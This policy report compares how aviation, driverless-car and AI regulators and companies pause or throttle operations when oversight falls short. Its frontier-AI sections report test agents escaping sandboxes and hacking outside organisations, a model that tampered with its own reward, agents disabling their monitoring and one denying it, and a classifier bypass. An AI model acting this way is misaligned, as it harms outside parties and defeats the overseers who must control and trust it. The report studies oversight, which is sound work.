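| 11 | 6% | 11 |
| 12 | 6% | 13 |
| 14 | 6% | 6 |
| 15 | 3% | 8 |
| 16 | 3% | 1 |
| 17 | None | Not given |

The FAA's *Cancellation and Replacement of Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations* (2025) held the cut in flights at 6% and let the agency change the percentage by posting a notice online instead of writing a new order. The FAA's *Cancellation of Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations* (2025) ended the cuts because staffing had remained sufficient. By contrast, the FAA set an end date of 24 October when it limited O'Hare to 2,798 flights a day in summer 2026 over concerns about the airport's capacity, according to CBS News' *FAA pushes back start of Chicago O'Hare Airport flight reductions to June*.

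### Did the flight cuts match the shortage?

In the Washington Examiner's *Air traffic controllers warn flight cuts won’t ease shutdown strain* (2025), several controllers said the cuts were too small to help. One said they were "performative" because the problem was the number of qualified people in the room. Another said that reducing Dallas-Fort Worth from 130 arrivals an hour to 117 would make little difference.

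A uniform cut in traffic can still leave controllers at the worst-hit facilities with more work than usual. If a fifth of a facility's controllers are absent and traffic falls by 10%, each remaining controller has 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125 times the usual work. If only 5% are absent, the same cut leaves each with slightly less than usual. A uniform percentage at 40 airports will therefore be too small in some places and larger than necessary in others. The FAA also kept its local measures in place, which could make up some of the difference.

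Airlines objected that they couldn't check the FAA's reasons for the cuts, because the agency cited safety reports and signs of stress in its data but published neither. All nine senior airline officials interviewed by The Air Current, an aviation news site, suspected some political interference. Senator Tammy Duckworth suggested at a hearing that the administration was using the cuts to pressure Democrats in the shutdown dispute, but the White House rejected this (Funk, 2025, *Trump held Americans’ Thanksgiving travel hostage to force through health care cuts*).

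Some people outside the administration also shared the safety concern. House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee Democrats (2025) noted that the head of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, thought such action was necessary, but they still asked what thresholds the FAA was using to change the percentage. Rick Larsen, the committee's senior Democrat, told The Air Current that he largely agreed with the reasoning after officials briefed him on the data. Publishing the data might have prevented much of the argument.

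By the end, airlines were complying poorly with the FAA's order to cut flights during the shutdown. On 14 November, when the order required a 6% cut, they cancelled 2% of scheduled US departures, according to The Hill's *FAA launches investigation into US airlines over flight cuts*. Miami Herald's *FAA closes probe into airline compliance with shutdown flight cuts* reports that on the last full day, when the requirement was 3%, they cancelled 0.25% at the 40 airports. The FAA decided that all but one airline had substantially complied, gave that one a warning and sought no fines.

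Airlines cancelled more than 10,000 flights in ten days, and nobody knows how many accidents, if any, the cuts prevented. The fall in staffing triggers isn't evidence that the cuts worked, because controllers were returning as the shutdown ended. But the episode shows that a regulator can reduce a whole industry's activity in steps when it is short of staff and restore it in steps as staff return.

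### Robotaxis with nobody to ask

Remote assistants for driverless cars mostly answer questions, such as whether a lane is closed, when a car can't interpret a situation. The car keeps control of the steering and brakes. Senator Edward J. Markey's office surveyed seven companies for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, and all of them refused to disclose how often their cars ask for help. Several said a car will usually pull over if it can't reach an assistant in time. No federal standard governs remote assistance.

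Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). That can be enough on an ordinary day, when cars need help at different times. Human Progress treats the ratio as evidence that the cars rarely need people (*As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*). It also reports that China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but has since relaxed the rule.

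Waymo's cars asked for help at around the same time during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. If 1,500 cars each needed one minute of an assistant's attention at once, 70 assistants would take more than 21 minutes to answer them, even if they handled no requests from other cities. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

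The shortage also affected Waymo's emergency hotline. City dispatchers trying to get the stalled cars moved called it 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that they once waited 53 minutes.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggests that poor sorting of requests may have made the delays worse. He observes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have needed to free particular cars first. A queue that treats every car separately could miss this. Smith also argues that a car that waits in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't, has not reached a safe state. In his view, regulators should arguably put such a car in a lower category of automation, one that still relies on a person to take over.

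Waymo's update for dark signals lets it tell the whole fleet about a regional outage. Its product director, Chinmay Jain, said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that the cars then "don't even need to reach out". Waymo also said it had improved staffing for major incidents, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that a company representative couldn't say how many people it had added. The update would be only part of any proof that the cars can handle an earthquake, and Koopman, the safety expert, told Insurance Journal (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that regulators should demand such proof.

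California adopted broader rules on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). They require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and they set qualifications and training for remote staff (Transport Topics, *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*). Local officials can also keep the cars out of an emergency area (ABC7 News, *Driverless cars can now get citations*). The 30-second limit would have helped the city's dispatchers in December. But it applies to calls from first responders, so a company could meet it even if its staff took much longer to answer requests from its own cars.

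China restricted the growth of robotaxi services after a similar incident. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, trapping some passengers for up to two hours, according to Fortune (2026). Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026)), and nothing here suggests that a lack of staff caused it. Baidu's Wuhan service was suspended during the investigation, according to The Edge Singapore. Beijing also stopped companies across the country from adding cars, which would have increased the number that might fail together, and from starting new tests or entering new cities. Existing services elsewhere could continue.

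The best-known American suspension had a different cause. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

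The department set no end date for the suspension, and Cruise had to satisfy it before the permits could return. Cruise kept its permit to test cars with a safety driver, so in principle it could continue with more human oversight. It chose to stop its driverless cars nationwide, and General Motors ended funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024. The incident also shows that an automatic safe state can be unsafe. Pulling over is usually right for a car, but this car did so without detecting that somebody was underneath it.

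### The Boeing 737 MAX and the proof needed to return

The grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX is a clear case of making a restart depend on evidence, although the aircraft was missing a safeguard rather than staff. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS acted on a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash. The FAA followed two days later, once evidence linked the two flights.

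Boeing repeatedly predicted that the MAX would return sooner than it did. In December 2019 the FAA's administrator, Steve Dickson, told the company that its schedule was unrealistic. The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, after 20 months. Before carrying passengers again, airlines still had to install new software that compared two sensors, change some wiring, test the sensor system and make a check flight with each aircraft. Pilots also needed new training.

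The FAA had nominally overseen the 737 MAX's original design, but an international panel of regulators found in 2019 that the agency had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently, partly because it had delegated much of the work to Boeing. While the MAX was grounded, the FAA also tightened its oversight by taking back from Boeing the job of certifying each newly built plane.

### Which features carry over to AI

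| | Nuclear plants | US flight cuts, 2025 | Driverless cars | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Crew below minimum or required equipment out of service | Too few controllers, plus safety reports | Car gets no answer, or a regulator finds a danger | Two similar crashes |
| Grace period | 2 hours for a missing crew member, none for the control room post; 72 hours for one diesel generator | Two days between announcement and first cut | Companies set their own limits for an unanswered request | None once the FAA ordered the grounding |
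| Partial operation | Yes, during the repair time | Yes, with 3% to 6% fewer flights | Yes, for example with safety drivers or a frozen fleet size | No passenger flights |
| Authority to stop | Operators on shift, and the NRC | FAA managers locally, its administrator nationally | The company and regulators | National aviation authorities |
| Restart test | Crew or equipment restored | Staffing stays sufficient | Company's judgement (Waymo), regulator's approval (Cruise) | Approved repair, new training and checks on each aircraft |

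A restart test is probably the easiest of these features to adopt, and AI law mostly lacks one. None of the seven binding instruments in Perez's survey fully specifies when a stopped system may resume. A benefits service that suspends its software until 1 March may still have 30 empty posts that day. If it stopped only because caseworkers were absent, it could wait until staffing had stayed above the minimum for, say, two weeks, much as the FAA waited a few days. If it stopped because caseworkers were missing errors, it would also need evidence that they now catch those errors, much as airlines had to test each repaired MAX.

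The data for such a test also need time to become final. The Department of Transportation announcement *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy & FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford Freeze* (2025) reported four staffing triggers for 12 November before the day was over. The FAA's later count was 13. Both were far below 81, so the decision to freeze the cuts would have been the same, but an automatic restart at "fewer than ten" would have come too early.

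AI operators could also decide in advance which services to drop first, as the FAA does. A controller with too much traffic then doesn't have to work out whether parachute flights matter more than landings. Such a list is useful only if the people on shift are allowed to act on it themselves. An AI team that needs a director's signature to pause a low-priority task may be unable to pause it because the director is absent.

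Grace periods are harder to transfer to AI. Suppose a nuclear plant loses its outside power once every 30 years. The chance of losing it during a particular 72 hours is about 1 in 3,650, so a plant with one broken backup generator will almost certainly repair it before needing it, and it still has the other. The imaginary benefits service, by contrast, needs its caseworkers constantly. If 720 terminations a day go out without proper review and 8% are mistaken, a three-day grace period would allow about 173 wrongful terminations. Its caseworkers are more like the operator at the controls, whose absence is allowed no grace period. A longer grace period might suit an AI system whose human overseer is a backup, needed only when several automatic limits fail.

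The figures come from physical systems that engineers have studied for a long time. Plants test their generators regularly and record the failures, and some have obtained limits longer than 72 hours by showing that the added risk is small. An AI supplier, by contrast, can change a model's error rate overnight with an update, and the cases the model handles can change too. An old measurement may then be a poor guide to how long the system can safely run without reviewers.

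AI failures can also be less independent than the failures of separate machines. Nuclear engineers have to allow for two generators failing for the same reason, but copies of one model share their weaknesses by design. Waymo's cars met the same unfamiliar situation at the same time and needed help from the same few people. An operator that staffs for average demand would therefore have too few reviewers when many copies need help at once. It could estimate that peak demand by simulating a fault that affects every copy, then check how many cases would be waiting after an hour and whether the system can hold them safely.

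## What do frontier AI developers do when monitoring or safeguards fall short?

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, run those models long before customers do. They train them on practice tasks, test them for dangerous abilities, and use them to write code and do research. At least twelve developers have published policies on managing the most severe risks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work because its safeguards had fallen behind.

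### Oversight inside an AI company

Staff at frontier AI developers cannot review everything their models do, so automated monitors scan the models' actions and written reasoning and page staff when something looks wrong. Security engineers keep the models in isolated computing environments called sandboxes. Testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and outside evaluators check some of this work.

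Monitoring uses resources that research teams also want. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. A team that switched off its monitor could therefore run about a fifth more work on the same machines.

Missing oversight can harm outsiders before a company releases anything. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. As Perez recounts, 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A rule that applied only to model releases would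 not have covered this test.

Anthropic then reviewed records of 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside evaluator's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it had checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

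Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was using a model internally that it had no plans to release. Internal use also carries risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that a model used heavily inside an AI company could manipulate how the company trains later models, or the evidence the company uses to judge their safety.

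A safeguard can also be missing for a long time without anyone noticing. Anthropic uses automated filters called classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. A company finds a gap like this only if it checks that each filter is running everywhere it should.

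### What the companies have promised

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. In version 3.4, in force since July, it promises to delay development or deployment in only two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

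In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but does not promise to.

It is unclear whether either promise applies now. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic's safety document for its newest model, dated a day earlier, said that this model had not met the threshold. Even if the threshold is met, OpenAI and Google may be too close behind for Anthropic to claim a clear lead, and Anthropic may lack strong evidence that its rivals are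 safe. In that case, neither promise would require a delay.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its policy promises to keep the safeguards described there or to "track and report" noteworthy deviations. It also says Anthropic should try hard to keep lasting changes from significantly raising the risk. If half of Anthropic's monitoring staff left, the policy would probably require the company to report the change, but not to stop using the model.

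OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework for not saying how confident the company must be that its safeguards work.

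OpenAI may also "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports. The company promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, and to remain more protective than the rival.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires an internal body to accept the remaining risk before "high-risk internal deployments" of models that have reached certain levels of ability in AI research or in evading oversight. For misuse, such as help with a cyberattack, it requires this check only before external deployment. Google may also count a rival's weaker safeguards in favour of releasing its own model, since the release would then add less risk.

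Outsiders would struggle to check how Google applies these rules. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers spent about four person-months on Google DeepMind's published argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. They could not establish which teams would use the model internally, what oversight would apply, or whether "internal" meant the AI researchers or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

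Signing the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably soon become so, it must reduce them to an acceptable level before proceeding, if necessary by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so how much this measure constrains companies depends a good deal on how closely the European Commission examines those criteria.

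| | What triggers a delay or restriction | A model already running | Competitors' conduct | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | A highly capable model, plus either a clear lead or safer rivals | Delay possible in those two cases; otherwise report lapses, with pausing optional | Determines whether the promise to delay applies | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and a separate trust if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks |
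| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High capability before release; Critical capability during development | Covers internal work at the Critical level | May lower the requirements, with public notice | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee can overrule them |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Remaining risk judged unacceptable | Company may update its risk assessment, with a new internal review if the safety case changes materially | Rivals' weaker safeguards can favour release | An unnamed "governance function" |
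| EU code, Measure 4.2 (2025) | Systemic risk unacceptable, or soon to be | Restrict, withdraw or recall if necessary | No exception in the measure | The company, supervised by the European Commission |

Only the EU measure clearly requires a company to act on a model already in use when its risks become unacceptable, whatever its rivals are doing. None of the four sets a minimum number of people to answer alerts. The company documents may change soon, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework.

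### Two delays at Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic, like the imaginary benefits office, had more work arriving than its reviewers could check. It trains models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts practice tasks and earns rewards for good results. A badly designed task lets the model earn the reward by cheating. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks, the model became willing to break out of a simulated sandbox and tamper with its own reward.

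Anthropic had automated checks for faulty tasks, but a person had to decide on each task the checks flagged. By spring, the company was producing tasks faster than it could vet them. It froze all changes to its production tasks for about a month, rebuilt the review process, and had task writers test and repair their tasks. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems and reinstated each one only after someone had fixed it.

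This was closer to throttling than to full suspension, because it stopped changes to the tasks but not necessarily all training. It also didn't fix errors in human review. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in training for longer. More reviewers would have shortened the queue but might have made the same mistake.

The second delay followed the hacking incidents. Anthropic paused higher-risk training tasks on unreleased models for several weeks and paused some of its hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August. Some tasks remained paused until a person could review them, and others until a better classifier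 was ready.

For its hacking tests, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task, and then alerts a human, so the task stops even if nobody answers the alert.

Anthropic could also find staff in a way that a public agency under a hiring freeze can't. In a security drive that began in April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work. In its account, Anthropic doesn't link either delay to the promises in its scaling policy, so the company seems to have stopped because managers thought it wise.

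### Astra and the 30-minute rule

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the paused work item by item to decide what could safely resume. On 7 August it determined that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached the Critical level for hacking, so it required its strictest security controls for all work involving Astra.

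On 18 August OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused until it could move them to more secure environments, giving priority to safety research. It had also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs.

Some Astra training continued under the new controls. Whether this complied with OpenAI's framework depends on whether a model that "may" be Critical already triggers the duty to halt development, and whether the new controls count as the safeguards that the framework requires. OpenAI left both questions open.

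OpenAI also adopted a rule for when its monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, and if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The default is therefore to stop when in doubt, the reverse of the benefits manager's ten-day setting.

Fortune (2026) describes this pause as automatic, but OpenAI's own wording leaves it to the teams. The difference could matter a great deal if nobody answers an alert overnight, because only an automatic pause would work without them.

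The delay could also be longer than 30 minutes, because OpenAI allows itself up to 30 minutes to issue the alert. A system can do a lot of damage in an hour. A review of Google's safety case cites Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost over $460 million in 2012 after its faulty software sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

In September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

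### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from everyone after a US government order about foreign nationals. The order came three days after Fable 5's public release, over a way to bypass the classifiers that sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies.

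Perez reports that the government disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic's condition for the staged return was a classifier that blocked the demonstrated method. This was a clear test for restarting but a narrow one, because blocking one way around a safeguard is weak evidence that others are blocked. The Astra pause mostly delayed OpenAI's own research, whereas the order against Anthropic took away a product that customers had already started using.

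### Who checks the monitors?

Rules that depend on alerts work only if the monitoring works. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. According to ABC News (October 2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, one agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. It is unclear whether the company stopped using the agents while it investigated. A 30-minute limit doesn't help if an agent has prevented the alert, so the company needs a separate way to confirm that its monitors are running.

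Outside evaluators could provide that check. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human intentions was low as of July 2026. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, it also thought the monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

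If, as METR argues, the risk is low mostly because the models can't yet do enough damage, Anthropic's conclusion may not hold for the next model, even if the company keeps every safeguard it has now. METR's review also suggests that outsiders who read only a company's published account may overestimate its oversight.

Both companies have since let evaluators work inside them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information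 and ask them to delay publication.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, as Zinner notes, although Anthropic's claim to have met its own threshold rests on expectations about such models. Anthropic said that publishing the information could help other developers move faster.

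The announced terms mainly cover access and publication, and don't appear to let an evaluator order a pause. Unlike a bank examiner, who can report to a regulator with power over the bank, an embedded evaluator who found that nobody was answering alerts could tell the company and perhaps the public, but would have to rely on one of them to act.

### Voluntary promises or binding conditions?

Anthropic's main argument for dropping its old promise is that no company controls the total risk. It says that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections determine how fast the field moves, and the careful one loses influence and the ability to do safety research on the best models. The company also found that fixed rules became outdated. It revised its definition of the automated research threshold in April and July 2026, and described it as difficult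 to put into practice. Legislators would probably have taken longer to correct the wording.

Anthropic's recent conduct partly supports the argument. At the end of November, it postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security, although no incident had prompted the delay (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*). It will also wait 14 days before using newly trained models for research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Voluntary policies can also become law, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the EU.

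In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi replies that people relied on the old promise, and that breaking it, even openly and for a good reason, makes later promises harder to trust, including those that companies and governments might need from each other. Zvi calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. A company is most tempted to rewrite a promise when it is hardest to keep, which is also when the public most needs the company to keep it.

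The competitor clauses add to this problem. OpenAI may relax its requirements after a rival releases a high-risk model without similar protections, and Google may treat that rival's lack of protections as a reason to release its own model. Anthropic's second promise to delay applies only if all its relevant rivals have strong safeguards. One careless developer could therefore loosen the commitments of all three companies without any of them violating its own policy.

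Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now also argues for binding rules. Mathur reports that Amodei wants companies to assess the risks before training new frontier models or using them internally, and regulators to have the power to block either. A law would apply to every developer in the country, which would ease much of the worry about falling behind domestic rivals, though not foreign ones. But the Fable 5 order, issued with little notice and no published finding, showed that a government can use such a power badly.

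California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide most of its content. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to comply with the law, so the state can't necessarily enforce the promises in their better-known safety policies.

The case for flexibility is much stronger when developers are judging what a model can do than when monitoring is missing. Experts can reasonably disagree about whether AI has doubled the pace of research, but they should find it far easier to agree on whether a monitor was running last night and whether anyone answered its alerts. Pausing only the unmonitored work is also less disruptive than pausing a whole company. OpenAI already requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, so a law requiring the same would cost it little for that model. The cost would fall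 mostly on developers that monitor less.

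## When does stopping do more harm than running without full oversight?

Whether stopping is safer depends on what happens during the pause. Pausing an unmonitored experiment mostly delays the developer's own research, but pausing AI in a clinic that uses it because it has no specialist can leave patients with nobody to examine their results.

### A comparison for each case

Suppose an organisation can use an AI system or a fallback, such as doing the work by hand. Five quantities per case are enough for a first comparison:

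- *b* is the benefit of using the system instead of the fallback, before subtracting harm from the system's own errors;
- *p* is the chance that the system makes a harmful error;
- *h* is the harm each error does;
- *q* is the share of errors that overseers catch;
- *c* is the cost of oversight.

If the fallback counts as zero, then:

value with oversight = *b* − *p*(1 − *q*)*h* − *c*

value without oversight = *b* − *ph*

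Suppose a system makes errors in 2% of cases (*p* = 0.02) and each error does $1,000 of harm (*h* = 1,000). Overseers prevent 70% of the errors (*q* = 0.7) and cost $2 per case (*c* = 2). The average harm per case is $20 without oversight and $6 with it, or $8 including the cost of the overseers. So the system is worth using with oversight if its benefit per case, *b*, is above $8, but without oversight only if *b* is above $20.

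| Benefit (*b*) | Value with oversight | Value without oversight | Better choice if all overseers are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −3 | −15 | Fallback (the system was never worth using) |
| 10 | +2 | −10 | Fallback, until overseers return |
| 30 | +22 | +10 | Keep running, if nothing else counts |

In the last row, suspending the system while the overseers are away would lose 10 per case. That doesn't justify getting rid of oversight, which adds 12 per case in every row.

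When some overseers remain, throttling the system to the number of cases they can review can be better than suspending it entirely. Suppose they can review 480 of 1,200 cases a day. At *b* = 10, running only those 480 is worth 960 a day, while running all 1,200 loses 6,240. At *b* = 30, throttling is worth 10,560 a day, but running all 1,200 is worth 17,760.

### What the comparison leaves out

Under this formula, the imaginary state-wide benefits service should let all 720 unreviewed terminations through every day, which is an uncomfortable result. Each recommendation has a 92% chance of ending a mistaken $300 payment, so it saves the treasury an average of $276 a month. It also has an 8% chance of wrongly costing a claimant $300, an average loss of $24.

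The answer would change if a wrongful termination did more than $3,450 of harm, as losing a home easily could. The calculation also treats a dollar saved by the treasury as equal to a dollar lost by a family with no savings. Some rights can't be weighed against savings in this way. An American agency can't use the formula to justify skipping the hearing that *Goldberg* requires before welfare payments stop. Rights can also be a reason not to stop, for example when a hospital has a legal duty to treat the patients its software was sorting.

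The error rate *p* may also change when nobody is checking. At *b* = 30, the system breaks even at an error rate of 3%. If the rate rises unnoticed from 2% to 4%, a gain of 10 per case becomes a loss of 10. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a hospital model for predicting sepsis whose poor performance had not been revealed by routine use. In an independent test, it scored only 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

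An organisation that can't review every case can still audit a random sample, though the sample needs to be fairly large. If auditors find 6 errors in 300 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.7% and 4.3%. If they find 30 in 1,500, the range narrows to about 1.4% to 2.9%, and its upper end is just below the break-even rate. At 12 minutes a file, the larger audit would take the service's 20 caseworkers about three days.

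The average harm can also be the same whether errors cause similar amounts of harm or include rare disasters. If *h* is 1,000, every error could cause harm of 1,000, or one error in a hundred could cause harm of 100,000 and the rest none. Compensation might repair the smaller harms but not a death. Irreversible harm is a reason to pause and find out more, unless waiting also causes irreversible harm.

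Finally, the deployer usually pays the oversight cost *c*, while other people suffer most of the harm *h*. In the example, oversight prevents 14 of harm per case and costs 2, so a deployer that bears less than one seventh of the harm saves money by dropping oversight. If a regulator lets the system keep running at *b* = 30 because a net benefit of 10 per case is better than none, the deployer can drop oversight and keep the savings, even though this reduces the net benefit from 22 per case to 10.

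Suspension can therefore be worthwhile even when it loses value at first. A 30-day suspension at *b* = 30 loses 10 for each case the system would have handled. If the suspension makes the deployer bring back overseers who would otherwise have stayed away, the extra 12 per case makes up the loss in 25 days. This works only if the deployer is able to find overseers.

### Reading X-rays without a radiologist

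In many places, penalties would not make a radiologist available to check chest X-rays for tuberculosis (TB). Nigerian Tribune's *10.6 million people develop TB, 1.1 million die globally in 2025* (2026) reports World Health Organization estimates that 10.6 million people developed the disease in 2025 and that 2.2 million of them went undiagnosed or unreported.

In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) issued a conditional recommendation that software "may be used in place of human readers" to interpret chest X-rays when screening or triaging people aged 15 and over for tuberculosis. The supporting evidence is of low certainty, but WHO (2025) kept the recommendation in later guidelines.

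WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains that trained X-ray readers are scarce and often disagree with each other. WHO's experts compared three products with human readers and found that their ranges of accuracy largely overlapped. They also thought the comparison might overstate how accurate human readers are in practice, because in many clinics the person reading the X-ray has no specialist training.

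The software scores each image but doesn't diagnose anyone by itself. People who score above a chosen threshold go on to further tests, usually of their sputum. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the software needs both these confirmatory tests and clinical oversight. The laboratory tests therefore catch most false alarms even when no radiologist has seen the image.

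Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, ran software on old X-rays from 93,319 patients in Yichang, China. Laboratory tests had confirmed TB in 273 of them. The software flagged 229 of the 273 (84%), while the radiologists' original reports had identified 70 (26%). The comparison is somewhat unfair to the radiologists, because they were doing general clinical work and got credit only if their conclusion named TB.

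The software also flagged 13,286 people without confirmed TB, or 58 for each case it found. If the alternative is no reading at all, these false alarms are the main harm the software adds. A patient it misses would have been missed anyway, though a normal result could discourage them from seeking help. A programme with little laboratory capacity could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms. In Yichang, a threshold of 0.75 would have found 189 of the confirmed cases, with about 23 false alarms for each.

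Where a few radiologists are available, they could read only the flagged images. In Yichang, this would have cut their reading by 85.5% without missing any case they had originally found. But they would never see the other 79,804 images, some of which might show other diseases. WHO lists the inability to detect other lung conditions as a drawback of replacing human readers.

These error rates are less certain than they look. For *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) screened 52,835 people in Uganda but didn't ask the 83% with the lowest scores for sputum. At the manufacturer's recommended threshold, the software caught 79.1% of cases if 0.1% of those people would have tested positive, but only 65.6% if 0.3% would have.

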